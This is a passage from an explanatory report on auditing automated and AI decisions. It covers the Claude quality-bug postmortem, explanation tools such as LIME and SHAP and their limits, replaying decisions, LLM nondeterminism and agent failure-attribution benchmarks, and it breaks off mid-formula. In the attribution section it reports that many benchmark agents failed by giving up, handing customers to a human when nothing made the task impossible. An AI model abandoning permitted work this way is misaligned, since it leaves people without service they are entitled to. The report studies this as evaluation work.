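A reviewer could not have identified any of these bugs from a decision record with only the prompt, the model version and the answer. They would also have needed to know which server and type of chip produced the answer, and which version of the surrounding software was running. Anthropic's own engineers suspected that the compiler bug had affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there, and withdrew the new code as a precaution. The postmortem is the company's own account. It gives the share of affected requests for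 the routing fault only, and it does not measure how much worse the answers became.

### One root cause or several

Many investigators look for a root cause, the underlying fault whose removal would have prevented the failure. This approach suits Robodebt fairly well, because the scheme would not have produced its false debts without the averaging step. In the Claude incident, it misled the engineers, who removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and that exposed the deeper bug. By 12 September, Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), referred to "root causes" in the plural.

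Researchers who study accidents have long criticised the search for a single cause. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that when the parts of a system interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another, small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Richard Cook, a physician, wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a serious failure needs several faults, none of which is enough alone. Nancy Leveson, an engineer, treats accidents as failures of control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She wants investigators to ask which part broke and why the organisation's checks allowed the fault to do harm.

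The compiler bug fits their view, because it did harm only after the engineers had removed the workaround, and the harm continued because the tests did not detect it. The three bugs together fit less well, because they arose separately and each would have harmed some users without the others. Their overlap slowed the diagnosis. An investigator who assumed that everything had combined into one failure could have been misled as badly as one who looked for a single fault.

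A long list of contributing causes can leave nobody responsible for fixing any of them. Investigators can reduce that risk by asking, for each cause, who could have removed it and whether removing it would have prevented the harm or only shortened it. Anthropic fixed the bug by replacing the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. It also promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live service, which should shorten the next incident.

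Rotterdam could not eliminate the bias in its model by removing one cause at a time. The city told the reporters that it had changed the model's selection of features four times. It still found bias in its own tests, and it stopped using the model in 2021.

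## How far can explanation tools recover a model's reasons?

Reviewers use explanation tools after a decision to estimate which inputs or training data mattered to it. The Rotterdam reporters made such an estimate themselves when they changed everyone's recorded gender and scored the data again. Explanation tools automate tests of this kind and condense the results into a few numbers or a sentence. This summary is easier to read than 500 decision trees, but reviewers often take it to mean more than it does.

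### A simple model of one decision

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME, a tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), builds a surrogate that only has to be right near one case. A reviewer can use it to ask which facts in a file pushed the score up or down. For a benefit claim that a model flagged as possible fraud, it works like this:

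1. The reviewer describes the claim as a list of facts that can be present or absent, such as a recent move or a missed appointment.
2. The program creates thousands of variants by switching off random groups of these facts.
3. It runs the model on each variant and records the score.
4. It gives more weight to variants that closely resemble the real claim.
5. It fits a weighted sum to the scores, using only a handful of facts, and reports the weights.

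The explanation program must be able to run the model but does not need access to its internal workings. In 2016, a laptop took less than three seconds to explain one decision by a model made up of 1,000 decision trees.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features it should find. It found more than 90 percent of them. But they warned that a model's scores may change so unevenly, even among very similar cases, that no weighted sum fits them. LIME can measure how well the surrogate fits, and a reviewer should ask for that figure along with the weights. The weights also depend on how similar a variant must be to count as "near", which the user decides.

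### Dividing a score among its features

SHAP divides the difference between a person's score and a comparison score among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method from game theory for sharing a gain among people who produced it together.

Suppose a credit score depends on two features, high income and no defaults. An applicant gets 0 points with neither, 10 with high income alone, 20 with no defaults alone, and 45 with both. Having both adds 15 points beyond the sum of the separate scores, and there is no obvious way to divide those points between the features. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the points each one adds.

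| Order | Points added by high income | Points added by no defaults |
|---|---|---|
| High income first | 10 | 35 |
| No defaults first | 25 | 20 |
| Average (the SHAP values) | 17.5 | 27.5 |

The general formula for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of features, and *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. The sum covers every feature set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features every fraction is ½, so high income gets ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (45 − 20) = 17.5.

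Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division meets three conditions: the attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These are reasonable rules for dividing points, but meeting them does not show that income caused 17.5 of the points.

The calculation also needs a baseline, the person or group whose values replace the missing ones. The figures above compare the applicant with someone who has a low income and past defaults. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with 40 points or more. The applicant has 45 and gets the loan whichever baseline the reviewer chooses, but the attributions change with the baseline.

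| Baseline | Baseline score | High income | No defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, past defaults | 0 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| High income, past defaults | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Low income, no defaults | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| All four kinds of applicant, equally common | 18.75 | 10.625 | 15.625 |

The importance an explanation tool assigns to a factor can depend on the comparison group, even when the calculation is correct. For example, a reviewer might examine a decision about a loan applicant who has a high income and has never defaulted. If the reviewer compares her with high earners who have defaulted, her income will appear to have had no effect. If the comparison is with low earners who have never defaulted, income will appear to be the only factor that mattered.

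When features are correlated, a reviewer must also choose between two versions of SHAP. Suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode, but people in some postcodes earn more. Interventional SHAP fills in the missing income from the whole reference group and gives postcode no credit. Conditional SHAP fills it in from people who share the applicant's postcode, so postcode gets some credit because it predicts income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. A reviewer who wants to know whether the software used postcode needs the interventional version. The choice is easy to overlook because, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), TreeSHAP, a program that calculates SHAP values for decision trees, offers both.

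### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with an income of £45,000. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to learn how the model works.

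To find a counterfactual explanation, a program looks for the smallest change to the input that flips the decision. In the credit example, an applicant with a low income and no defaults has 20 points, below the threshold of 40. A high income would raise her score to 45. Anyone can check this by running the model on her file with the income changed.

Deciding which change is smallest is harder. Someone has to judge whether £5,000 more income is a bigger change than one default fewer, and that can't be worked out from the model. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several counterfactuals, but there may be many to choose from. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and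 Evolving Data* (2026) lists qualities that researchers look for, such as changing few features and describing a person who could plausibly exist. But it finds no clear guidelines for measuring how good a counterfactual is, beyond checking that the decision changes.

A counterfactual explanation can be accurate and still be bad advice. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. A bank advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again at 34, but the model may treat a 34-year-old with $14,000 differently from a 32-year-old with the same amount. If she saves $16,000 to be safe, a sufficiently irregular model could still refuse her. The researchers propose that the bank work out the range within which its advice holds and print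 it with the explanation. On their sample card, the advice is to save 100 Deutschmarks, and any larger sum will also do, provided the applicant does not open a checking account.

For a past decision, a counterfactual mainly shows a reviewer where to look, such as the car entry in Bismillah Bee's case.

### Tracing a decision to the training data

Training-data attribution estimates which past cases a model's output depends on. A reviewer might use it after finding that a model gives young people high scores for no apparent reason. The standard tool is the influence function, which *Under the Influence* (2026) traces to work by Koh and Liang in 2017. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if the developer retrained the model without one training example.

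Rotterdam's training data included 52 people under 27. If 26 of them had committed fraud, a much simpler model that gave every young person the group's average fraud rate would score each of them at 50 percent. Removing one fraud case would lower the score to 25/51, or about 49.02 percent, a drop of 0.98 percentage points. An influence function estimates this drop without recalculating the average. It uses how quickly the average falls as that one case loses weight, and predicts a drop of 0.5/52, or about 0.96 percentage points.

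The estimate is good because an average changes smoothly. In a neural network, the program can only roughly estimate how millions or billions of weights would shift together. For language models, the results are often doubtful. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed training examples or changed how much they counted.

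A training text can also get a high influence score for reasons unrelated to the behavior under review. Suppose a language model drafts a prejudiced refusal letter, and a reviewer searches for the training text behind it. The highest-scoring text may share the letter's layout or subject but contain no prejudice. *Under the Influence* points out that earlier tests on language models' training data did not explicitly check whether the top-ranked texts had the property in question.

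Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) present a newer method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They adjust the model slightly towards a given output, then away from it, and measure which training texts it becomes better or worse at predicting. Their method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call tracing outputs to training data a fundamental open problem. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of attribution may give an incomplete view. All these methods also require the training data, which operators often withhold.

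### Different tools, different answers

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several tools to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. They counted it as a disagreement if, for example, the tools gave different top features, or if one tool showed a bankruptcy counting towards a loan refusal and another showed it counting against refusal.

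The researchers then ran six tools, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models. One was a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features. In 10 of the 15 pairs of tools, the two tools ranked the features of several defendants in roughly opposite orders. On a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of photographs very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings, but two tools that ranked single pixels showed almost no correlation (0.001).

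When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86 percent of responses indicated that the practitioner either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite tool, or did not know what to do.

Some of these disagreements are less alarming than they look because the tools measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct, since each follows from its own definition of importance. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to differences in how tools fill in missing features and credit combined effects, such as the extra 15 points in the credit example. Changing the settings of a single tool can also produce disagreement, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes for software that detects floods in radar images. Anyone who submits an attribution as evidence should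 therefore state the version, baseline and settings.

Explanations can also disagree because they come from different models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that those making the same predictions could have substantially different attributions, especially if one used trees and the other was linear. If reviewers cannot get the operator's model and build an imitation instead, it may reproduce the decisions well, but explanations of it may still give the wrong reasons for them.

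*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a lender has two nearly identical income figures, one from the employer and one from the tax office. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on the employer's figure and the other on the tax office's. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes between runs, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. The reviewer can avoid this by declaring the two figures tied, but then the ranking is incomplete. In practice, a reviewer can treat the two figures as a single "income" feature.

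### What an attribution leaves out

SHAP compares an applicant's score with the average for a reference group, so a positive attribution for income does not show that more income would raise the score, though many people read it that way. Suppose income is a model's only feature, an applicant earning £30,000 scores 50, and the reference group averages 40. SHAP gives income 10 points whether earning £1,000 more would raise the applicant's score or lower it, because the calculation does not measure how the score changes just above or below £30,000.

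*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers every method that, like SHAP, is both complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear means that when features do not interact, each gets the attribution it would get on its own. If the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including those that neural networks can represent, a reviewer who relies only on these attributions cannot be sure of predicting how the model responds to a change in a feature any better than by random guessing. The proof constructs models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but have identical attributions, because they also differ far away, where the baseline lies. The theorem does not apply if the reviewer knows that the model is simple, for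 instance that it is linear.

A theorem about the worst case might not matter for real models, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases from each dataset, they used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They then changed the feature to check the predictions. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that examine only the neighbourhood of a case sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

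The researchers' remedy is to run the model repeatedly with altered inputs. Suppose that a reviewer wants to know whether a 5 percent change in a feature can move the output by more than 1 percent, and that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five randomly chosen changes would detect this 92 percent of the time. If ten features can vary together, a similar detection rate takes about 20,000 runs. That is still quick for a computer, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

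Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases more than the decision alone does. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if the tree is limited to a few successive splits. Counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth models in general but informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. The tools therefore work best on fairly simple models. A reviewer of a complex model needs further evidence, such as how far the explanation holds for similar people.

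The proposal for explanation cards shows what this evidence might look like. It describes a model that predicts heart disease, in which a 43-year-old patient's SHAP value for age is −0.22 and a 53-year-old's is about zero. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise among similar patients, but the predicted risk falls when the researchers increase the patient's age and change nothing else, because the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also depend on age. A doctor who relied on the SHAP values might therefore wrongly conclude that the model would rate the younger patient as a higher risk in ten years' time, so the card also plots how the predictions for the 50 most similar patients change as their ages vary.

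### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues distinguish settings where everyone wants the same thing from those where interests conflict. A developer looking for a fault in their own model wants the most revealing explanation. A bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge.

They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can defend several choices of tool, settings and reference group, and pick among the results without lying. In their toy example, changing the reference group moved nearly all of the attribution from one feature to another. Whoever controls a model can shape what explanation tools show. The applicant has nothing to compare the explanation with, and even an expert can usually check only whether it is consistent with the model, not whether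 it is the right one.

An explanation can also look convincing when the model has learned nothing useful. The researchers trained a model on breast cancer data to 96 percent accuracy, then trained the same type of model on randomly assigned diagnoses. For the patient they plotted, it was hard to tell from the SHAP values which model had been trained on the real diagnoses.

They conclude that an outside examiner who can run the model should ignore the operator's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. That is good advice for an auditor with access, but it is less useful to a refused applicant who receives only a letter. A counterfactual at least gives that applicant a specific claim that someone with access could later check. An explanation card would contain more such claims, but the operator also writes the card, so it needs the same outside check.

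### What the tools can still do

SHAP values can be calculated exactly for some models. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value for that feature and the average. In general, an exact calculation has to consider every set of features, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) explains that for collections of decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids most of this work because the trees' outputs add up. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists a few other types of model with exact methods. For the rest, programs such as Kernel SHAP estimate the values by running the model on a sample of the feature sets.

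An exact calculation removes sampling error, so two reviewers with the same tree model, baseline and version of SHAP will get the same numbers. Reviewers still have to choose a baseline, and they can still misread the values in the ways Bilodeau and colleagues describe. The values can also shift if the training data changes a little. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) shows how to calculate a range for each value, based on how far it could move if a few extra cases reached the tree's endpoints. Some analysts train a tree model to imitate a neural network and apply TreeSHAP to the imitation, but the result is exact only for the imitation.

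Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest treating explanations as summary statistics. Like an average income, an attribution is useful to someone who knows what it leaves out, and it can suggest what to test next.

Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments support this use. One of their models classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57 percent. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions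 to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of the students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model. The fault was unusually easy to see, but the students found it from only ten cases.

A reviewer of a fraud model could do the same. If SHAP values across a few hundred flagged claims suggest that the language code matters, the reviewer changes that code in the stored claims, runs the model again, counts how many flags disappear, and cites that count as evidence in the report.

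The table shows whether each tool gives an exact answer to the question it is designed to answer, an estimate or nothing useful. "Small learned models" are linear models and small collections of decision trees. The entries for language models assume a short answer such as "approve" or "refuse".

| Tool | Rule-based systems | Small learned models | Neural networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
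| LIME | Estimate, but reading the rules is better | Estimate | Estimate | Estimate, often unstable |
| SHAP | Exact if there are few inputs | Exact for a stated baseline | Estimate | Estimate, often unstable |
| Counterfactual | Exact | Exact | Exact that the change flips the decision; estimate of the smallest change | Estimate, because repeated runs can differ |
| Training-data attribution | Nothing useful, as there is no training data | Exact if the reviewer can retrain without the example | Estimate | Estimate, often weak |

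## Can a past decision be run again, and what does a rerun show?

Replay means running a past decision again from its record, either unchanged or with one thing altered. For example, a reviewer can change the language code in stored claims and run the fraud model again. Replay is fairly easy with this kind of model because the operator can keep the model, the code and the inputs. It is harder with an agent, whose decision also depends on replies from other systems and on a language model that may produce a different output from the same input. The reviewer therefore has to decide which conditions to repeat and which parts of the two runs to compare.

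### Four ways of going back over a decision

Suppose an agent refused a claim for subsidised food after searching the vehicle register and finding a car in the husband's name. A reviewer could go back over the refusal in four ways.

| Method | What the reviewer does | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Follows the stored searches, replies and messages in order, without running anything | What the agent did and what information it had |
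| Rerun with the same inputs | Gives the same model the same claim and lets it work through the case again | Whether the system repeats its decision, and how often |
| Rerun with recorded results under another model | Gives a different model the claim and the register's stored replies | Whether the other model would have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence |
| Counterfactual replay | Repeats the run with one thing altered, for example with the car removed from the register's reply | Whether that thing affected the decision |

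Reading the record takes less work than any other method and is often the only one a reviewer needs. If the register's reply names a different man, the reviewer has found the error. But the reviewer cannot tell from reading alone whether the agent would have refused the claim anyway, for instance because of the family's income.

When an agent reruns a decision with the same inputs, it can search either today's register or a copy from the day of the refusal. If it searches today's register, a different decision may only reflect a correction that a clerk has made since. Using the copy rules out changes to the register as the cause. Vispute and Kadam suggest using live systems to check whether a problem has been resolved.

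The third method is called mock replay. A program compares what the old and new models concluded from each stored result, then their final verdicts. An operator could run it on 50 past cases before switching to a new model. If the new model looks up something that the old one never did, the record contains no reply. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that the experimenter needs an explicit rule for such requests. One option is to stop the run and report it as incomplete.

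If a rerun gives the same decision, the record probably contains what the reviewer needs to reproduce it, but this doesn't show that the decision was right. For example, rerunning Robodebt's averaging step would produce the same false debt every time.

### What has to stay the same

A rule-based system or a fixed learned model should repeat its decision exactly if the reviewer holds these things constant:

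- the inputs as they stood that day, including any outside database the software consulted
- the rules or model weights, the feature code and the threshold
- the date that the software treats as "today"
- the seed, a starting number that determines any random draws
- whatever the software had stored from earlier cases
- the supporting software and type of chip, which can change the rounding of a score close to the threshold

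Reviewers can easily forget to account for the date when they rerun a decision. The bank in the earlier example refused a shopkeeper a loan over a payment she had missed eleven months before, just inside its one-year limit. If a reviewer reruns her application two months later and the program reads the date from the computer's clock, the missed payment is thirteen months old and the program approves the loan. The reviewer might then wrongly conclude that the original refusal was a malfunction.

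Information the software stored from earlier cases causes a similar error. Suppose the software that matches people to cars keeps a list of corrections. The claimant appeals, and a clerk adds a correction saying that her husband and the car owner are different people. A year later, a reviewer restores the old register and model but loads the current list of corrections. The claim now passes because the list includes a correction made after the original refusal.

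Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, call this hindsight leakage and measured it in software that searches for tables and passages. The software used a memory of past searches to rank new results. The researchers froze the documents and ran each search both with a memory that held only earlier searches and with one that could also draw on later searches. They kept everything else the same, including the number of memory entries the software could use.

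Access to later searches raised the share of relevant tables and passages among the top 100 results by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points. The increase appeared in all 12 combinations of subject area, order of searches and search method. Most of these tests used an artificial order of searches, but the researchers also found a 2.72-point increase in a set of technical questions with real dates.

The leak also hid how much this kind of memory harmed the search, which worked better with no memory at all. Suppose the software finds 80 percent of the relevant items without a memory, 70 percent with a memory of earlier searches, and 74 percent when later searches leak into that memory. The true loss is 10 percentage points, but the faulty rerun shows a loss of only 6, which hides 40 percent of the damage. In the experiments, the leak hid between 33 and 48 percent of the damage. The leak exaggerated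 the benefit of a different, simulated memory that did improve the search.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish when a document became available, when the system observed an event, and when somebody built the memory. A rerun is valid only if the first two times fall before the decision, regardless of when the memory was built. A reviewer can therefore rebuild a memory years later if every entry has a date and the program leaves out entries from after the decision. The researchers record which entries influenced each result and reject any historical rerun that used a later entry. Their measurements concern search results, so they give no estimate of the size of the error in decisions about benefits or loans. But the same mistake is possible in any system that learns from its own earlier cases.

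### Why a language model can answer differently at zero temperature

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters a language model's choice of each token, which is a word or part of a word. The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. Take the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

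- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the first sum.
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first.

A language model's probabilities come from a very large number of such sums. Adding the numbers in a different order usually changes the probabilities only slightly, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight change can reverse their ranking.

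Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the changes in order mainly to batching. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the chip divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The answer to one person's claim can therefore depend on how busy the service was at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times, but the lab's researchers got identical results when they repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the team behind a widely used program for running language models, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

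Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The researchers then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched.

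This fix slows the service down. A smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers without the fix and 55 seconds with it. The researchers cut the longer time to 42 seconds by improving one of the calculations. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the SGLang team later reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent.

The slowdown can be greater when only a few users need a repeatable answer. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests together on one server, which produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower calculations and output fell to 415 tokens a second. They propose generating text at full speed, recalculating short stretches in a fixed way, and going back whenever the two versions differ. More than half of the requests in their tests never had to go back. With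 this method, an operator could limit the slowdown to decisions that someone may later review, such as a refusal of benefits.

To measure how far a single difference spreads, Gond and colleagues also ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches. The two versions usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference. If the first difference is in an agent's search query, the agent may base the rest of its run on different evidence.

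Setting a seed does not guarantee an identical rerun, because a seed controls only the random draws and does not remove numerical differences between runs, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a test in which thousands of requests were sent to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds. The outputs still differed occasionally, with the differences concentrated at a small number of positions in the text. According to *DiFR* (2025), an exact match requires the same model, the same serving software and the same type of chip. An operator that rents its model usually controls none of these.

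A reviewer can still run the claim many times and report how often each answer comes up. If 992 reruns out of 1,000 refuse the claim, the original refusal was typical of the system. If 520 refuse it and 480 approve it, the outcome was close to chance. A single rerun that differs from the record is weak evidence of tampering, since the original answer may have been one of the rare ones. Even a thousand reruns show only how the service behaves under today's traffic, which may differ from the traffic on the day of the decision.

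Sometimes a reviewer cannot run the original model because its supplier has changed or withdrawn it. Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *ReplayRCA* that researchers can keep a model at one version if they can download its weights, but not if they can use it only through a supplier's service. Once a supplier has withdrawn such a model, outside reviewers can read the record or try the case on a successor. If the successor approves a claim that the old model refused, the reviewers learn something about the successor but little about why the old model refused it.

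Outside systems change too. A web page the agent read may have disappeared, or the department may have rewritten its guidance. Stored replies solve this only for the questions the agent asked the first time.

### The same decision by different paths

Even when the decision is the same, the agent may have reached it differently. Khatchadourian examined 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two sets of 50 invented financial cases. In one set, the agent investigated a suspicious transaction and chose to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate it further. In the other, it fixed, escalated or quarantined faulty data. Each agent handled each case three or eight times.

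On the faulty-data cases, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84 percent of cases, but it used the same tools in the same order in only 26 percent. Some of that variation may be harmless, because independent searches can happen in either order. In 44 percent of cases, however, the agent used a tool in one run that it did not use in another.

One of these cases, DQ-001, concerned a trade with a negative price. All three runs ended in quarantine.

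| Run | Tools in order | Recorded decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Details of the fault, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, reference data, escalation to a human | Quarantine |
| 2 | Details of the fault, reference data, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, earlier fixes | Quarantine |
| 3 | Details of the fault, reference data, earlier fixes, earlier fixes, earlier fixes | Quarantine |

The second and third runs took the same path. The first took a different one, and it was the only run in which the agent called the tool that alerts a person. A reviewer who compared only the decisions would have missed this. The log contains the names of the tools but not their inputs or outputs, so a reviewer cannot tell from it why the paths diverged or whether the alert went through.

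When the program that ran the experiment could not find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it recorded the last option on the list as the decision, which for faulty data was "quarantine". The log does not mark where this happened, so some of the agreement, possibly including DQ-001, may come from the program rather than the agent.

An agent based on the open model GPT-OSS showed the opposite pattern. It used the same tools in the same order in every run of three suspicious-transaction cases but reached different decisions. Reviewers therefore need to compare the decision and the sequence of tools used, and preferably the requests and replies too.

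The number of reruns affects how consistent an agent appears. If an agent gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73 percent. Eight runs will all agree only 43 percent of the time. An operator could therefore make its agent look more consistent by running each case fewer times.

### Changing one thing

Counterfactual replay, which means rerunning a decision with one thing changed, can reveal what the decision depended on. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that consult a log of their earlier actions and the scores those actions earned. Suppose the log gives strategy A a score of 0.9 and strategy B a score of 0.1, and the agent chooses A. It may have followed the scores, but it may also have preferred the name "A" or taken the first entry in the log. The researchers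 swap the scores, rename the strategies or move whole entries, one change at a time, and check whether the choice changes. In their tests on commercial language models, swapping the scores changed decisions, but moving whole entries did not.

An unchanged rerun can miss a decision's dependence on where entries appear in the log. Researchers trained five pairs of small programs, and both programs in each pair made the same choices from the original logs. When the researchers moved entries around without changing any score, one program in each pair kept all its choices, while the other changed between 54 and 80 percent of them.

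A language model can give different answers to the same log, so the researchers run each version of the log twice and subtract the variation between runs of the same version. For example, if the original and altered logs lead to different choices in 30 percent of comparisons, and two runs of the same log differ in 20 percent, the alteration accounts for 10 percentage points.

### Looking for the decisive step

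After an agent fails, the operator wants to know where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction, followed by suitable later steps, would have turned the failure into a success.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 annotated failures from the logs of 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts read the logs and named the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took them about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own annotations and settled these by discussion. They did not rerun the systems, so the labels are their judgments about what would have happened.

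The researchers then asked language models to do the same job. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2 percent of cases. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy was close to zero. Newer methods do better, and the best published results in a 2026 comparison are 52 percent on the shorter, automatically generated systems and 28 percent on the hand-built one.

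Naagarajan and Streif (2026) made that comparison in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They also found that a method may score high without any understanding of the log. They collected failures of agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In three groups of these failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time. Canale and Soulis overstate this result by citing the range as if it applied to existing benchmarks in general. On the Who&When benchmark, the best rule based only on position is right 12 to 16 percent of the time.

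The rule did so well because most of these agents failed by giving up. An agent might hand the customer over to a human even though nothing it had done made the task impossible. No single step ruined such a run, so the researchers by convention labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end.

Naagarajan and Streif used replay to count the failures that had a point of no return. For each failure, a program looked for the earliest change to the customer database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. It found such a change in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11 percent. The share was 36 percent for the airline and 2 percent for the shop. When tested on only these cases, the last-step rule did little better than guessing.

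For many failures, which step counts as "decisive" depends on how the term is defined. When the researchers told one language model to count giving up as the decisive step, its accuracy on one group of failures rose from 41 to 85 percent. The model had apparently processed the logs well enough before but identified a different kind of mistake.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

Canale and Soulis avoid labels by testing whether a proposed correction works. Their benchmark, ReplayRCA, uses a simulated online shop in which agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final state of the shop's records against the correct result, down to the cent. A second language model, the diagnoser, reads the full log of a failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why, and it must choose one step and one replacement action. The test then works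 as follows:

1. The program restores the shop to its state just before the chosen step. It does this by repeating all the earlier actions and checking that every reply matches the record exactly.
2. It carries out the replacement action and shows the agent the result.
3. The original agent continues on its own to the end. The program repeats this five times and counts the successes.
4. The program restores the same state again, carries out the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue five more times. These runs are the placebo.
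5. It subtracts the placebo's success rate from the success rate after the replacement.

In symbols, the score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is

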